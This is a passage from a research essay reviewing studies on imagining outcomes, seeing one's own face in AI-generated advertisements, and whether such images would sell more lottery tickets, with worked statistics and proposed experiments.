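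If the picture makes imagining easier, it should have the largest effect on people who struggle to picture themselves rich. It should also prevent the backfire that Sherman and colleagues found with obscure symptoms, because the player no longer has to imagine the event unaided. *Beyond the Obvious*, by Pham, Meyvis and Zhou, reports four studies of how vivid information affects decisions. People with naturally vivid imaginations were rarely more influenced by it than others, and sometimes less. This fits the first prediction if they already had pictures of their own.

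If instead the picture replaces imagining, a player who glances at it and scrolls on should be less affected than one who spends half a minute imagining the event, and the difference should be largest for people with vivid imaginations. *The As-If Machine* offers weak evidence for this. Participants contributed most of the feelings in their stories and the AI contributed most of the physical detail, and those who accepted more of the AI's text did not feel closer to the event. The evidence is weak because participants chose how much to accept, but it doesn't support the idea that more supplied detail has more effect.

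An experiment could test whether pictures of the viewer make imagining easier or replace it by giving four groups the same printed odds for the same draw. One group would do nothing further, one would imagine winning, one would see a generated picture of themselves as winners, and one would see the picture and then imagine winning. *Visualizing in the Mind's Eye* (2026), a wildfire study, already uses part of this design. Its participants read that their home had a 1%, 5% or 9% chance of burning within 30 years, illustrated with icons that differed between groups, and then reported how they perceived the probability and how much they would pay to remove the risk. For a lottery, researchers would need a more precise measure than a rating scale, such as asking whether a jackpot is more or less likely than a given run of heads in coin tosses (27 in a row is close, at about 1 in 134 million).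 If pictures make imagining easier, the group that sees the picture and then imagines should give the highest estimates. If pictures replace imagining, the group that only imagines should give higher estimates than the group that only looks, and a poor likeness could push the estimates of those who look below those of people who saw no picture.

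## When imagining an outcome changes what people do

Lotteries make money when people buy tickets, and people can buy them without thinking they are more likely to win than before. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that imagining an outcome changes behaviour, beyond evidence that it makes the outcome seem more likely. Behaviour is harder to study because observing people takes longer than giving them a questionnaire, so researchers have often settled for asking people what they intend to do or remember doing.

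In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people to spend three hours collecting donations for the American Cancer Society, and 4% agreed. He asked others only to predict whether they would agree to such a request, and nearly half said they would. When this second group received the real request, nearly a third agreed. Their predictions were too optimistic, but making them seems to have led many more people to volunteer.

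### The cable television experiment

Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter measured both belief and behaviour in 1982. Their laboratory work involved 206 students. According to a later summary by Sherman and colleagues, those who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Wishful thinking can't fully explain this, because people don't want to be arrested.

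To measure behaviour, the three psychologists studied 79 homeowners in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. A researcher visited each home to talk about cable television. Some homeowners heard a plain description of its benefits, such as saving money on petrol and babysitters by staying in. Others were asked to imagine much the same benefits, in a script that began "take a moment and think of how". Afterwards, those who had imagined using cable said they viewed it more favourably and were more inclined to subscribe.

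The study had so far measured only the homeowners' intentions. Some weeks later, an employee of the cable company visited the same houses and offered a free trial week, followed by a subscription. He did not know which talk each household had heard. About 47% of the homeowners who had imagined using cable subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who had only received the information.

With 79 people, those percentages rest on a handful of households. A split of 38 and 41 homeowners fits them:

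$$\frac{18}{38} \approx 47\%, \qquad \frac{8}{41} \approx 20\%.$$

On these numbers, the difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences compatible with the data) of about 8 to 48 points. If three of the 18 subscribers had said no, the result would have just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment is decent evidence that the imagining talk sold more subscriptions, but it gives a poor estimate of how many more.

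It also leaves some doubt about which part of the talk persuaded people. The imagining version addressed the homeowner as "you" throughout, while the plain version described what people in general could do with cable. A salesperson who spoke to homeowners about their own evenings, without asking them to imagine anything, might have been just as persuasive.

A bigger problem with applying the result to lotteries is that a player who pictures a trip to Fiji and buys a ticket will almost certainly not get the trip. A homeowner who pictures an evening in front of the television and then subscribes will get that evening, and picturing it may even help them work out whether they want the service. Picturing Fiji doesn't help a player decide whether a ticket is worth £2.50. The belief results don't solve this problem, because they came from different people imagining different events. Gregory and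 colleagues did not show that anyone bought anything *because* an event had come to seem more likely.

### Imagining oneself in the act

In Craig Anderson's experiments on repeatedly imagining acts such as donating blood, people's intentions changed when they imagined themselves performing the act, but not when they imagined somebody else doing it. This gives some reason to expect a picture of the viewer to have more effect than a picture of a model. But Anderson recorded what people said they would do, not whether they did it.

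People can picture themselves doing something through their own eyes or from the outside, as an observer would see them. Lisa Libby and colleagues compared the two viewpoints in *Picture Yourself at the Polls* (2007). On the eve of the 2004 presidential election, they instructed registered voters in Ohio to picture themselves voting from one viewpoint or the other. Those who took the observer's viewpoint came to see themselves as more strongly pro-voting. Afterwards, 90% of them reported having voted, compared with 72% of those who had pictured it through their own eyes.

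The turnout figures are self-reported. If the observer's viewpoint made people see themselves as voters, it may also have made them more likely to say they had voted even if they hadn't. And since both groups pictured voting, we can't tell from the comparison whether the observer's viewpoint raised turnout or the first-person viewpoint lowered it.

A self-depicting image always uses the observer's viewpoint, because the player has to see their own face. That viewpoint may help advertisers less than it helped the Ohio researchers, because the Ohio voters were picturing the act that the researchers wanted to encourage. Libby and colleagues' explanation is that people who watch themselves act tend to treat the act as a sign of what kind of person they are, so seeing themselves at a ballot box may lead them to conclude that they are voters. A picture of a player on a beach may instead lead them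 to conclude that they are a traveller, which gives them no more reason to buy a lottery ticket than to book a flight. A picture of the player buying the ticket would be a closer equivalent, but neither the Washington app nor the EuroMillions lens offered one.

*How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour* (Thomas, Hannula and Loftus, 2007) provides the most troubling evidence about self-reports. The study recruited 48 students who usually had between 5 and 15 caffeinated soft drinks a week. Some spent 20 seconds imagining replacing these drinks with something caffeine-free, and did so again a week later. The rest imagined replacing cigarettes. Two weeks after that, a different experimenter asked all of them about their health habits. The students who had imagined giving up caffeine reported 4.9 drinks a week, down from 9.0. The others reported 8.0, down from 8.5.

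That is a very large change for 40 seconds of imagining. The students were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because only two of the 48 suspected a link between the imagining and the questionnaires, and both were in the comparison group.

Thomas and colleagues ran a further experiment that separated imagining from personal content, which the cable study had not done. Participants either imagined a scenario or only read it, and the scenario either was or was not personally relevant to them. At the end, the researchers also asked them to recall their answers from the beginning.

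| Task | Weekly drinks, first report | Weekly drinks, later report | First report, as later remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined a self-relevant scenario | 11.1 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Read a self-relevant scenario | 10.0 | 7.0 | 10.2 |
| Imagined a scenario not relevant to them | 11.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Read a scenario not relevant to them | 11.2 | 11.0 | 9.6 |

Personal relevance seems to matter a good deal, since just reading about oneself was associated with a drop of three drinks a week. Imagining an outcome added to this drop but did little without personal relevance.

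As the last column shows, people who had imagined the self-relevant scenario reported about half as many drinks as before, yet strangely, they remembered their earlier answer as being just as low. Perhaps they drank less and then forgot how much they used to drink, or perhaps they drank as much as ever and imagining the scenario changed how much they thought they drank. Nobody measured their drinking independently, so the experiment can't separate these possibilities. Those who only read the self-relevant scenario remembered their first answers almost perfectly, which makes their smaller reduction easier to believe.

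A survey asking lottery players whether a picture of themselves led them to buy more tickets would therefore be almost useless. Purchase records would be much better, and an operator that sells tickets through an app already has them.

Imagining has also changed observed behaviour outside sales. Thomas and colleagues cite a 1987 study at a psychiatric clinic, in which outpatients who imagined staying in therapy, and explained why they had stayed, were much less likely to drop out. Explaining may have contributed as much as imagining. Still, these patients pictured what they went on to do, as Anderson's participants and the Ohio voters had.

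### The typical size of the effect

Single experiments on this topic tend to be small, so it helps to look at meta-analyses, which combine the results of many. They usually express an effect as Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average of those who imagined and the average of those who did not, divided by the standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{imagined}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}.$$

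Cole, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing the effects of mental simulation on behavior change*, reviewed experiments from sport, health, education and other fields, and called the overall effect on behaviour moderate. Earlier meta-analyses had estimated the effect at $d$ = 0.48 and 0.53. When $d$ is 0.5, the average person who used mental simulation does better than about 69% of those who did not.

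The cable result can go on the same scale by way of odds. The odds of subscribing were 18 to 20 among those who imagined and 8 to 33 among those who did not, a ratio of about 3.7. A standard conversion then gives

$$d \approx \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}\,\ln(3.7) \approx 0.72.$$

If the effect of imagining had been a more typical 0.5, about 38% of the homeowners who imagined using cable would have subscribed, not 47%. Small experiments that become famous often overstate an effect, so 38% is probably the better guess for cable television.

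Research on imagining outcomes is a poor guide to whether people will buy lottery tickets. Much of it concerns skills, such as pointing accurately or playing a sequence on the piano, where imagining serves as practice, but practice doesn't improve anyone's chances of winning a lottery. Imagining can also strengthen people's confidence that they can do something, an effect that *A theory-based behavior-change intervention to reduce alcohol consumption in undergraduate students* traces to the psychologist Albert Bandura. That may well help someone who doubts that they can refuse a drink, but few people doubt that they can buy a lottery ticket.

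Cole and colleagues also note that people in a control group may imagine the behaviour unprompted, which shrinks the measured effect of asking people to imagine it. This problem would be acute for lotteries. Players already daydream about winning, so an advertisement that pictures the win for them may add very little.

One earlier review of 62 experiments found that the effect of imagining had halved after 14 days and fallen below 0.1 by 21 days, although a later review of health studies found no such decline. Fading would be a serious weakness in a programme meant to keep someone exercising for a year, but it matters much less to a lottery advertiser whose viewers can buy a ticket on the same phone a minute later.

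### When the picture is hard to form

Asking people to imagine a product can also put them off it. In *Fluency of Consumption Imagery and the Backfire Effects of Imagery Appeals*, Petrova and Cialdini (2005) found in three studies that an appeal to imagine a product made participants like it less when they had poor imagery abilities or the advertisement did not present the product vividly. In a related experiment, the two psychologists invited Americans to consider a holiday in Bulgaria. Asking them to imagine themselves there helped when the accompanying photograph was sharp, but not when it was blurred.

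These results are about preferences, and participants didn't have to book a trip to Bulgaria. They fit the idea that people judge an outcome by how easily they can imagine it, which also explains why obscure symptoms made a disease seem less likely. Someone who struggles to picture a holiday may take that difficulty as a sign that the holiday isn't very appealing.

An older lottery slogan that told people to imagine a win risked making those who found it hard to imagine less interested in playing. A generated picture reduces this risk, which may be the most practical advantage that AI gives the advertiser. The advantage is smaller when the player has to supply the idea. Someone who can't think of an answer to "What Would You Do With Powerball Money?" has nothing to type into the Imagine Lens, and may end up a little less interested than if nobody had asked.

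### Fantasies and effort

Another objection to imagery appeals is that, even when the picture is vivid and delightful, imagining the steps toward a goal has often worked better than imagining that one has reached it. Researchers call the first *process simulation* and the second *outcome simulation*. *Mental Simulation to Promote Exercise Intentions and Behaviors* (2021) gives the usual argument for outcome simulation, which is that it motivates people to act. But Lien Pham and Shelley Taylor found in 1999 that students who pictured themselves studying for an exam did better than students who pictured themselves getting a high grade.

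The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has argued that pleasant fantasies can reduce effort. She distinguishes them from expectations, which are judgements of how likely an outcome is. A fantasy is an enjoyable picture of the outcome, however unlikely. In 2002 she and Doris Mayer reported on German graduates looking for work. Those who expected to succeed did better over the following two years. Those who often had positive fantasies about their careers sent out fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less.

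Graduates who daydream a lot may differ from the rest in other ways, so this result alone doesn't show that the fantasies caused the worse outcomes. Oettingen and Heather Kappes later ran experiments in which they prompted people to fantasise. Those who had pictured an idealised future were less energised afterwards, as measured by blood pressure in one case. The proposed reason is that enjoying imagined success partly relaxes people, as though they had already achieved it.

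The two randomised trials in *Theory-Based Interventions Combining Mental Simulation and Planning Techniques to Improve Physical Activity* fit this account only in part. Both tried to get people to exercise, one by combining planning with picturing the steps and the other by combining it with picturing the outcome. Neither worked. The researchers suggested that idealised outcomes may have distracted participants from what they needed to do, but acknowledged that this could not explain why picturing the steps also failed.

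Lottery pictures are a nearly pure case of outcome simulation, because they show the holiday and leave out everything that comes before it. Even if Oettingen is right that fantasies like this sap effort, the pictures may not make people less likely to buy a ticket. Buying one takes a minute and £2.50, so there is much less effort to sap than in a job search, which takes months of unpleasant work.

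Research on charity supports this reading. In 2013 Kappes, Eesha Sharma and Oettingen reported that people who had a positive fantasy about a crisis being resolved became less willing to help when the request was large, but not when it was small. Buying a single lottery ticket is a small request, so this finding suggests that the fantasy would not deter someone from buying one, but it doesn't show that the fantasy would cause the purchase.

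Some consumer research suggests, however, that advertisers are choosing the less effective picture. Jennifer Escalas and Mary Luce invented a vitamin product and asked some students to imagine fitting it into their daily routine, and others to imagine the improvement in their health. The students who imagined the routine were more interested in buying it. The study again measured stated intentions, and vitamins only work if people keep taking them, so the routine is part of the product. If the result did extend to lotteries, a dull picture of the player choosing numbers on a phone would sell more tickets than a picture of the player on a beach. An operator could test this cheaply by showing the two pictures to randomly chosen customers and comparing their purchases.

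Fantasies might also reduce effort on things other than buying tickets. A player who wants a houseboat can buy lottery tickets or save up, and saving is the kind of slow, tedious task that fantasies seem to undermine. A picture of the houseboat could therefore make the player save less without changing how many tickets they buy. Nobody has tested this with lottery images, and a study that recorded only ticket purchases would not detect it.

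## What seeing one's own face adds to an advertisement

A generated picture of a houseboat already shows a lottery player what winning could bring. Putting the player in the picture adds self-referencing, which means processing information by relating it to oneself. Self-referencing tends to improve memory and liking. Researchers have tested for about fifteen years whether it also makes advertisements more persuasive, and in small experiments it usually has. But most of those experiments recorded opinions, not purchases, and a June 2026 study found that people become less willing to buy once a face in an advertisement resembles them too closely.

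### Memory, attention and liking

In 1977 the psychologist T. B. Rogers and two colleagues gave people a list of adjectives and asked a question about each one, such as whether the word was in large type, whether it meant the same as another word, or whether it described them. In a surprise memory test afterwards, people were best at recalling the words they had compared with themselves. The usual explanation is that people know more about themselves than about almost anything else, so a new fact they connect to themselves is linked to more existing memories, any of which can later help them recall it.

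A lottery can sell more tickets just by reminding players of Friday's draw, since those who forget it won't buy one. Attention matters for the same reason. Most of the faces in a social media feed belong to other people, so someone scrolling through it is likely to stop at their own.

A person's liking for a product can change without any reasoning about it. *Implicit self-referencing* (2012) reports three experiments in which associating an object with participants changed their attitude to it, even though they had not chosen it and did not own it. Perhaps most people have a fairly good opinion of themselves, and some of it carries over to the object. Jang, Lee and Asada, in *Self-imagery and advertising effectiveness*, found that imagining oneself produced a better attitude to an advertisement, and more interest in buying, than imagining another person did. They attributed the difference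 to a stronger sense of presence, the feeling of being inside the scene.

People may also resist an advertisement less when it shows their own face. *Putting the me in endorsement* tested product recommendations from a digital assistant that people believed was tailored to their own characteristics, and reports evidence that self-referencing explains the assistant's influence. It suggests that consumers distrust advertising but "may not know how to be skeptical of themselves".

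None of these effects involves the player's beliefs about the odds. Someone could notice the lottery, remember the draw and like the brand while knowing how slim the chance of a jackpot is.

### The viewer as endorser

The experiments closest to the selfie campaigns began with Ahn and Bailenson (2011), *Self-endorsing versus other-endorsing in virtual environments*, which compared advertisements showing the viewer with the product to ones showing a stranger with it. In the first of its three experiments, which used online advertisements, people who saw themselves liked the brand more and were more willing to buy it. Photographs also persuaded people more than text did.

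*Doppelgangers* (Bailenson, 2012) describes how researchers used imaging software to put participants' heads on the people in billboards for invented brands, for example on someone holding up a soft drink. Participants remembered those brands better and preferred them, even though the heads were obviously pasted in. This result suggests that a lottery picture does not have to look real to be effective. Bailenson added that LinkedIn had used the idea in job advertisements that included the applicant's own photograph.

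In the second experiment, participants in immersive virtual reality preferred the brand of clothing that their virtual self wore to the brand that others wore. In the third, interactivity appeared to be another reason why virtual selves persuade. A camera lens, which responds to the user, could therefore be more persuasive than a finished picture in a feed.

Ahn and Bailenson also found evidence that the effect worked through self-referencing, meaning that seeing oneself led people to relate the brand to themselves, which improved their opinion of it. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because researchers can randomly assign whose face a participant sees, but can only observe how much the participant then thinks about themselves. People who think about themselves a lot might like brands more whichever face they see.

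Using invented brands keeps participants' existing opinions from affecting the experiments, but it also makes the results harder to apply to lotteries. A single picture can supply most of what a participant knows about an invented soft drink. Nearly every adult in Britain already has an opinion of the National Lottery, shaped by decades of draws, losing tickets and television advertisements, so one selfie may have less influence.

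A 2017 follow-up, *Self-endorsing in Digital Advertisement*, reports a first experiment with 63 people and unfamiliar brands. Advertisements with both the viewer's name and picture improved attitudes to the brand more than advertisements with the picture alone or neither. The lottery images in the published accounts include the viewer's face but not their name, which any app that already knows it could easily add.

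The second experiment, with 75 people, compared advertisements that participants had created with ones somebody else had created. With existing brands, and after the researchers adjusted for prior opinions of them, participants related an advertisement to themselves more (self-referencing) when they had created it. People who did this more also tended to feel that the brand matched who they were, and to like it more. Creating the advertisement was linked to liking the brand only indirectly, through self-referencing and then that sense of a match. The experiment did not measure sales.

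Selfie campaigns differ in how much of the picture the player creates. In the Washington app and the EuroMillions lens, players supplied little more than a face. Someone who types their own wish into Snapchat's Imagine Lens creates much more of the picture, so if the 2017 result carries over, that picture should have the strongest connection to the player. The advertiser should also have the least control over it.

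In *#WowItsMe*, Krick, Krause and colleagues (2023) reported three further experiments on what they call own-face advertising. They started from the meaning transfer model, an older theory of celebrity endorsement in which a celebrity's associations pass to the product and then to the buyer. For example, an actor can make a watch seem glamorous, so that its owner feels glamorous too. They reported that credibility and attractiveness, the usual strengths of an endorser, take on "interesting twists" when the endorser is the viewer.

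Seeing one's own face might work differently in a lottery advertisement than in one for a soft drink. Viewers who see themselves holding a soft drink get no glamour from the endorser beyond their own. In a lottery picture, the glamour comes from the beach, and the product supposedly connects the viewer to it. This differs from a billboard with the viewer's head pasted on, and a player could enjoy the picture without crediting the lottery with anything more.

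### Watching a virtual double

Exercising takes more effort than changing one's opinion of a brand. In *Virtual Self-Modeling*, Fox and Bailenson (2009) measured how much people exercised after seeing a virtual double of themselves. They photographed students, built three-dimensional heads from the photographs and put the heads on generic bodies. The students then watched the figures through a virtual reality headset.

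In the first experiment, 63 students did required arm exercises and could then continue or stop. For some, the double grew 1% narrower with each repetition and widened again while they stood idle. In the second, with 53 people marching on the spot, the changing figure had either the participant's head or a stranger's. In the third, 73 people only watched, and reported the next day how much they had exercised since.

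| Experiment | What participants saw | Average exercise afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | Own double, changing weight | 16.0 repetitions |
| First | Own double, unchanging | 1.7 repetitions |
| First | Empty room | 0.6 repetitions |
| Second | Own double, changing weight | 62.2 repetitions |
| Second | Stranger, changing weight | 28.2 repetitions |
| Third | Own double running | 142 minutes |
| Third | Stranger running | 67 minutes |
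| Third | Own double standing about | 62 minutes |

The second experiment gives the clearest estimate of the face's effect because nothing else changed. The difference of 34 repetitions is a fairly large effect (Cohen's $d$ of about 0.70), close to that in the cable television experiment. Both samples were small. Participants in the second experiment did anywhere from 0 to 215 repetitions, so a few very active people could change the average substantially.

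In the other two experiments, seeing one's own face had little effect by itself. People who saw their double standing still exercised no more than people who saw a stranger running, and barely more than people who saw an empty room. The doubles in the lottery campaigns are shown on holiday and do not change in response to anything the player does. An app in which the player's generated house grew by a room with every ticket would be closer to the first experiment, but none of the lottery campaigns described so far did that.

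Seeing a reward was also unnecessary. In the second experiment, some people saw the figure lose weight when they exercised and others saw it gain weight when they rested, but the two groups exercised about equally (49 and 40 repetitions, a difference well within chance). Fox and Bailenson thought participants might have already known that exercise was good for them, whatever happened to the figure. That explanation may not apply to lottery tickets, which players know will probably lose.

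It is unclear why the doubles worked. Bailenson later wrote that people who watched themselves run became more confident that they could exercise. The 2009 paper, however, did not examine such confidence and lists this as a shortcoming. If confidence was the reason, the effect should be weak for something as easy as buying a ticket.

Seeing a double can also affect people in opposite ways. Bailenson described another experiment in which students watched their doubles eat sweets and gain weight, or eat carrots and lose it, then filled in questionnaires near a bowl of sweets. After seeing their doubles eat sweets, men ate more sweets and women ate fewer. Averaging the results for men and women could have hidden both reactions, and the same might happen with a picture that delights some gamblers and embarrasses others.

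Generative AI has since made doubles cheaper and more lifelike. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), He, Ding and colleagues made short videos that put participants' faces on the bodies of fitter models, whose build the participants had picked as their ideal. For a week, nine people watched these videos before exercising, ten heard encouragement in a clone of their own voice, and nine received only ordinary instructions. Every day, they all did as many crunches as they could and held a wall-sit (sitting against a wall without a chair) for as long as possible.

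Between the first day and the end of the week, the video group improved on crunches by about 62 percentage points more than the instruction group. On wall-sits the difference was 31 points with a standard error of 43, which is too imprecise to show that the video helped. The cloned voice gave no reliable benefit, and many participants found it funny or distracting.

A second study followed 31 people for four weeks, but only 15 stayed to the end. The video group kept its higher level of performance but improved more slowly after about two weeks, and participants described getting used to the videos. Such habituation matters less for a Snapchat lens that leads the menu for a single day than for an app that shows players a weekly image of themselves winning. The comparison group watched no daily video, so He and colleagues cannot say whether the participant's own face mattered or whether a video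 of a fit stranger might have worked just as well.

### The similarity peak

These experiments all compared the viewer's face with a stranger's, or with no face. Software can now produce faces with any degree of resemblance in between. Arno De Caigny of IESEG School of Management and Gudrun Roose of Ghent University used this capability in *Is Similarity in Advertising a Double-Edged Sword?* (*Journal of Advertising Research*, June 2026).

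In two studies, purchase intention rose as an AI-generated face became more like the viewer's, peaked at about 57% similarity, and then fell. The Advertising Research Foundation's *Issue Summary* (2026) reports that advertisements did best at 50–70% similarity. De Caigny and Roose call the decline a "too-similar-to-me" effect and suggest that a very close likeness may cause discomfort, seem intrusive, or make people more aware that somebody is trying to persuade them.

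Software calculates the percentage by comparing pictures. According to the Advertising Research Foundation's *Inside the Journal of Advertising Research*, the method is new and based on images, so it does not depend on viewers' ratings of how alike two faces look. If the software uses something like the cosine measure that image developers use to check a likeness, a score of 57% does not mean that 57% of the features match. Two ordinary photographs of one person, taken in different light, would rarely score 100%. Different software would put the peak at a different number, so an advertiser who aimed for 57% with another tool could miss it.

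The result seems to contradict Ahn and Bailenson, who found that the viewer's own face beat a stranger's. It need not. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that purchase intention $I$ follows a symmetrical curve around the peak, with $s$ standing for similarity between 0 and 1:

$$I(s) = I_{\max} - c\,(s - 0.57)^2.$$

An exact likeness ($s = 1$) then loses $0.43^2c \approx 0.18c$ from the maximum, while a face with no resemblance ($s = 0$) loses $0.57^2c \approx 0.32c$. The viewer's own face would do worse than the face at the peak but better than any face that scored below 14%. Both findings can therefore be true, although the real curve may well be lopsided, and the fall to the right of the peak could be steep enough to eliminate the advantage.

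The older likenesses were also poor. In Fox and Bailenson's second experiment, participants rated their own doubles at 2.7 on a five-point scale of resemblance, against 2.0 for strangers. People exercised more after seeing a figure that looked only somewhat like them, which is roughly the level of resemblance at which De Caigny and Roose would expect a face to work best. The pasted heads of 2011 were real photographs, so crude technology cannot explain every positive result. Still, *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports the finding stated in its title, and a lottery that uses current models may achieve a closer resemblance than the early researchers did.

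Earlier research fits the rising half of the curve. Ahn and Bailenson (2014), in *Self-endorsed advertisements*, concluded from the evidence at the time that even the slightest connection between a person and a virtual self adds persuasiveness. *A Tiger and a President* cites two studies in which researchers blended a little of someone's face into a stranger's. People trusted or preferred the blended stranger without noticing the blending, so they had no reason to feel watched.

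On the falling half of the curve, people probably still identify with a face even when it looks too much like their own. *Avatar Visual Similarity for Social HCI* (2024) describes a user study with three levels of likeness, in which participants generally identified more strongly with avatars that looked more like them. If that also holds for advertisements, people who see a near-copy of themselves recognize it but object to finding it there.

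### When the viewer asked for the picture

Whether the peak applies to a lottery selfie depends on what people object to. If they object to intrusion, a player who opened a lens and took the photograph has little cause for complaint, and the right-hand side of the curve should flatten out. That player would probably be more annoyed by a 57% likeness, which looks like an agreeable stranger or perhaps a cousin, because a selfie app is supposed to show the player's own face.

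A player who asks for a picture can still be uncomfortable with the result if the teeth are wrong or the body is someone else's, and a near-perfect copy may cause more discomfort than an obvious cartoon. The logo on a sponsored lens makes its purpose plain from the start. This could lower the player's resistance, because there is no hidden purpose to discover later, or raise it, because the player may be on guard throughout.

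The Advertising Research Foundation does not specify in its accounts whether participants had asked to see their likeness. Until someone tests whether asking makes a difference, the peak at partial resemblance is a better guide to unrequested pictures, such as the advertisements that Snap has reserved the right to make from faces it already has on file. An advertiser using such pictures might do better with a partial resemblance than with the user's real face. The blending methods used in image research could produce that resemblance, and viewers might never notice.

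A separate study, described in an abstract from the Advertising Research Foundation, found the same rise and fall for personalisation in AI-generated advertisements in general. Moderate tailoring helped, but excessive tailoring made people uneasy about manipulation and privacy. So the decline may come as much from the advertiser seeming to know too much about viewers as from the use of their faces.

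### Personalised advertisements in the field

Field tests deserve more weight than their short history might suggest, because they record what customers do. Researchers have tested personalised generated advertising on 21,328 customers of an Indian retailer, and a 2026 study of advertising on Meta found no significant gain in engagement. Neither advertised with images of the viewers, so these tests are evidence about whether tailoring an advertisement works, but not about what the viewer's own face adds.

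The largest body of field data concerns AI-generated images that were not personalised. *AI in disguise* analysed more than 16 billion impressions and 116 million clicks, from over seven thousand advertisers in nearly 50 product categories. Advertisements with AI-generated images got more clicks than those with images made by people, but only when they did not look like AI. Viewers took intense colour as a sign of AI and large faces as a sign of human work.

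A winning selfie can't easily pass that test. The player knows they weren't in Fiji, so the image is obviously artificial however good it looks. An artificial look can suggest carelessness or deceit in an ordinary advertisement, but that disadvantage may not carry over to a lens, where users want the artificial look. Clicks, the measured behaviour, made up only about 0.7% of impressions, and most people who click on an advertisement do not go on to buy.

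In *Your world, Your ads*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Lazarov (2026) tested deepfake advertisements, which use realistic AI-altered footage, on 133 people in four groups. Matching the advertisement to participants' stated preferences did not raise their intention to buy an unknown brand, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. People who were more aware of deepfakes found the advertisements less realistic, which made them more conscious of the fakery and less inclined to buy.

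This does not contradict the 2017 experiment, in which the viewer's name and picture helped unfamiliar brands, because personalising by preference and personalising by face are different treatments. But it suggests that knowing only that an advertisement is personalised tells us rather little about its effect. A lottery that illustrates a player's wish for a houseboat may get a different result from one that adds the player's face to a stock photo of a beach.

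### Remembering what never happened

Pictures of oneself can also alter memory. In 2002 the psychologist Kimberley Wade and colleagues showed 20 adults a childhood photograph doctored to place them in a hot-air balloon. After three interviews, half remembered at least something of a ride they had never taken. Wade and Maryanne Garry later found that a written account of an invented event produced more false memories than a picture did, so the effect is not unique to photographs.

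Virtual doubles can have a similar effect on children. Bailenson described an experiment by Kathryn Segovia, his graduate student at the time, who built avatars of 60 children and had the children watch a figure swim with whales. A week later, more than half of the school-age children who had seen their own double believed that they had really swum with whales. Many added details, such as what they had eaten beforehand.

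A generated picture of a lottery player could give them a false memory of the place it shows, especially if the scene is ordinary. Many players have been to Rome or New York, and in ten years one of them might mistake a generated picture in an old camera roll for a real photo from a trip. Players are unlikely to form a false memory of winning £107 million, because their bank balance would contradict it.

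A weaker form of the error would matter more to an advertiser. People sometimes remember a scene but forget where it came from. A player who vaguely recalls standing on that beach might find the idea of going there more familiar and therefore more plausible. This is conjecture, because the false-memory experiments concerned the past and did not measure how likely participants thought the event was to happen in future.

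### The missing experiment

No participant in these experiments was offered a bet or asked to estimate the odds of one. No one seems to have directly tested how seeing images of oneself affects gambling, although such a test would not be hard to design.

Participants would take a selfie and ask for a picture of a jackpot winner's holiday, after being told that they might or might not appear in it. The software would randomly show each participant an empty beach, a stranger on the beach, the participant on the beach, or someone there whose face is halfway between the participant's and the stranger's. All four groups would see the same printed odds. Each participant would then receive £10 to keep or spend on real tickets, and would say whether they thought winning a jackpot was more or less likely than tossing various numbers of heads in a row.

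Comparing the player's face with the stranger's would show what seeing one's own face adds. If the player's face sold more tickets without changing the answers about coin tosses, liking or attention would be the likelier explanation. If the answers also changed, a shift in how likely players judged outcomes to be would be a possible explanation. The halfway face would test whether the similarity peak still appears when people have asked for the picture.

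Researchers could study pictures that viewers did not request by using a method from Fox and Bailenson, who photographed their participants about six weeks beforehand for what looked like an unrelated study. A second group of participants would then see their own faces without expecting to. An ethics committee would want good reasons for that, and would certainly want the researchers to exclude people with gambling problems from the whole experiment.

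The main obstacle is size. Suppose 20% of people who see the stranger buy a ticket and the player's own face raises this to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for significance, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.20(0.80)+0.25(0.75)\bigr]}{(0.25-0.20)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

people, or some 4,400 for all four groups. The 2017 experiments had 63 and 75 participants in total.

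A test needs far fewer customers if the picture is chosen at random *after* the selfie. If an operator instead offered the lens to a random half of its customers and only one in ten used it, an effect of 5 percentage points among users would shrink to half a point across that half. Detecting it would take about 100,000 customers in each half. Comparing people who used the lens with people who ignored it would take far fewer, but the result would be nearly worthless, because people who choose to see themselves as lottery winners were probably already more likely to buy a ticket.

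## Why people buy lottery tickets

In September 2025 a EuroMillions ticket cost £2.50, and the jackpot returned about 77p of that on average. Whether a picture of the player winning can sell more tickets depends partly on why people accept such a poor bet. Economists and psychologists have three main explanations, and a vivid picture of winning would change something different in each. Players may think a win is more likely than it is. They may know the odds but give a tiny chance a large decision weight, so that it influences their choice far more than its size warrants. Or they may be paying for anticipatory pleasure, the enjoyment people feel before they know an outcome, such as when they daydream about the prize before the draw.

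| Explanation | What the player believes | What a vivid picture could change |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged odds | A win is likelier than it really is | The win seems likelier still |
| Large decision weight | The published odds are right | The same odds count for more in the choice |
| Anticipatory pleasure | The published odds are right but hardly matter | The daydream becomes more enjoyable |

One player can fit all three rows, and ticket sales can't be used to tell which apply. Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2023), in *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, point out that if people get some enjoyment from any chance of winning, however small, they will behave as if they overweighted small probabilities. The difference still matters for judging the advertisement, because a picture that makes a win seem more likely makes the player's beliefs less accurate, while one that improves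 the daydream gives the player a little more enjoyment for the same £2.50.

### What players believe about the odds

Most people do not think lotteries are generous. In April 2020, Lockwood and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Americans and analyzed 2,879 responses. State lotteries pay out about 60% of their revenue in prizes, but the average guess was 29%. The survey also asked people how much they would win back if they bought a very large number of tickets, and how much an average player would. For 65% of people the two answers were the same, and those who expected to beat the average spent hardly more than anyone else.

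The typical American seems to underestimate how much lottery tickets pay out on average. They could still overestimate the chance of winning the jackpot, for example by thinking it is one in a million.

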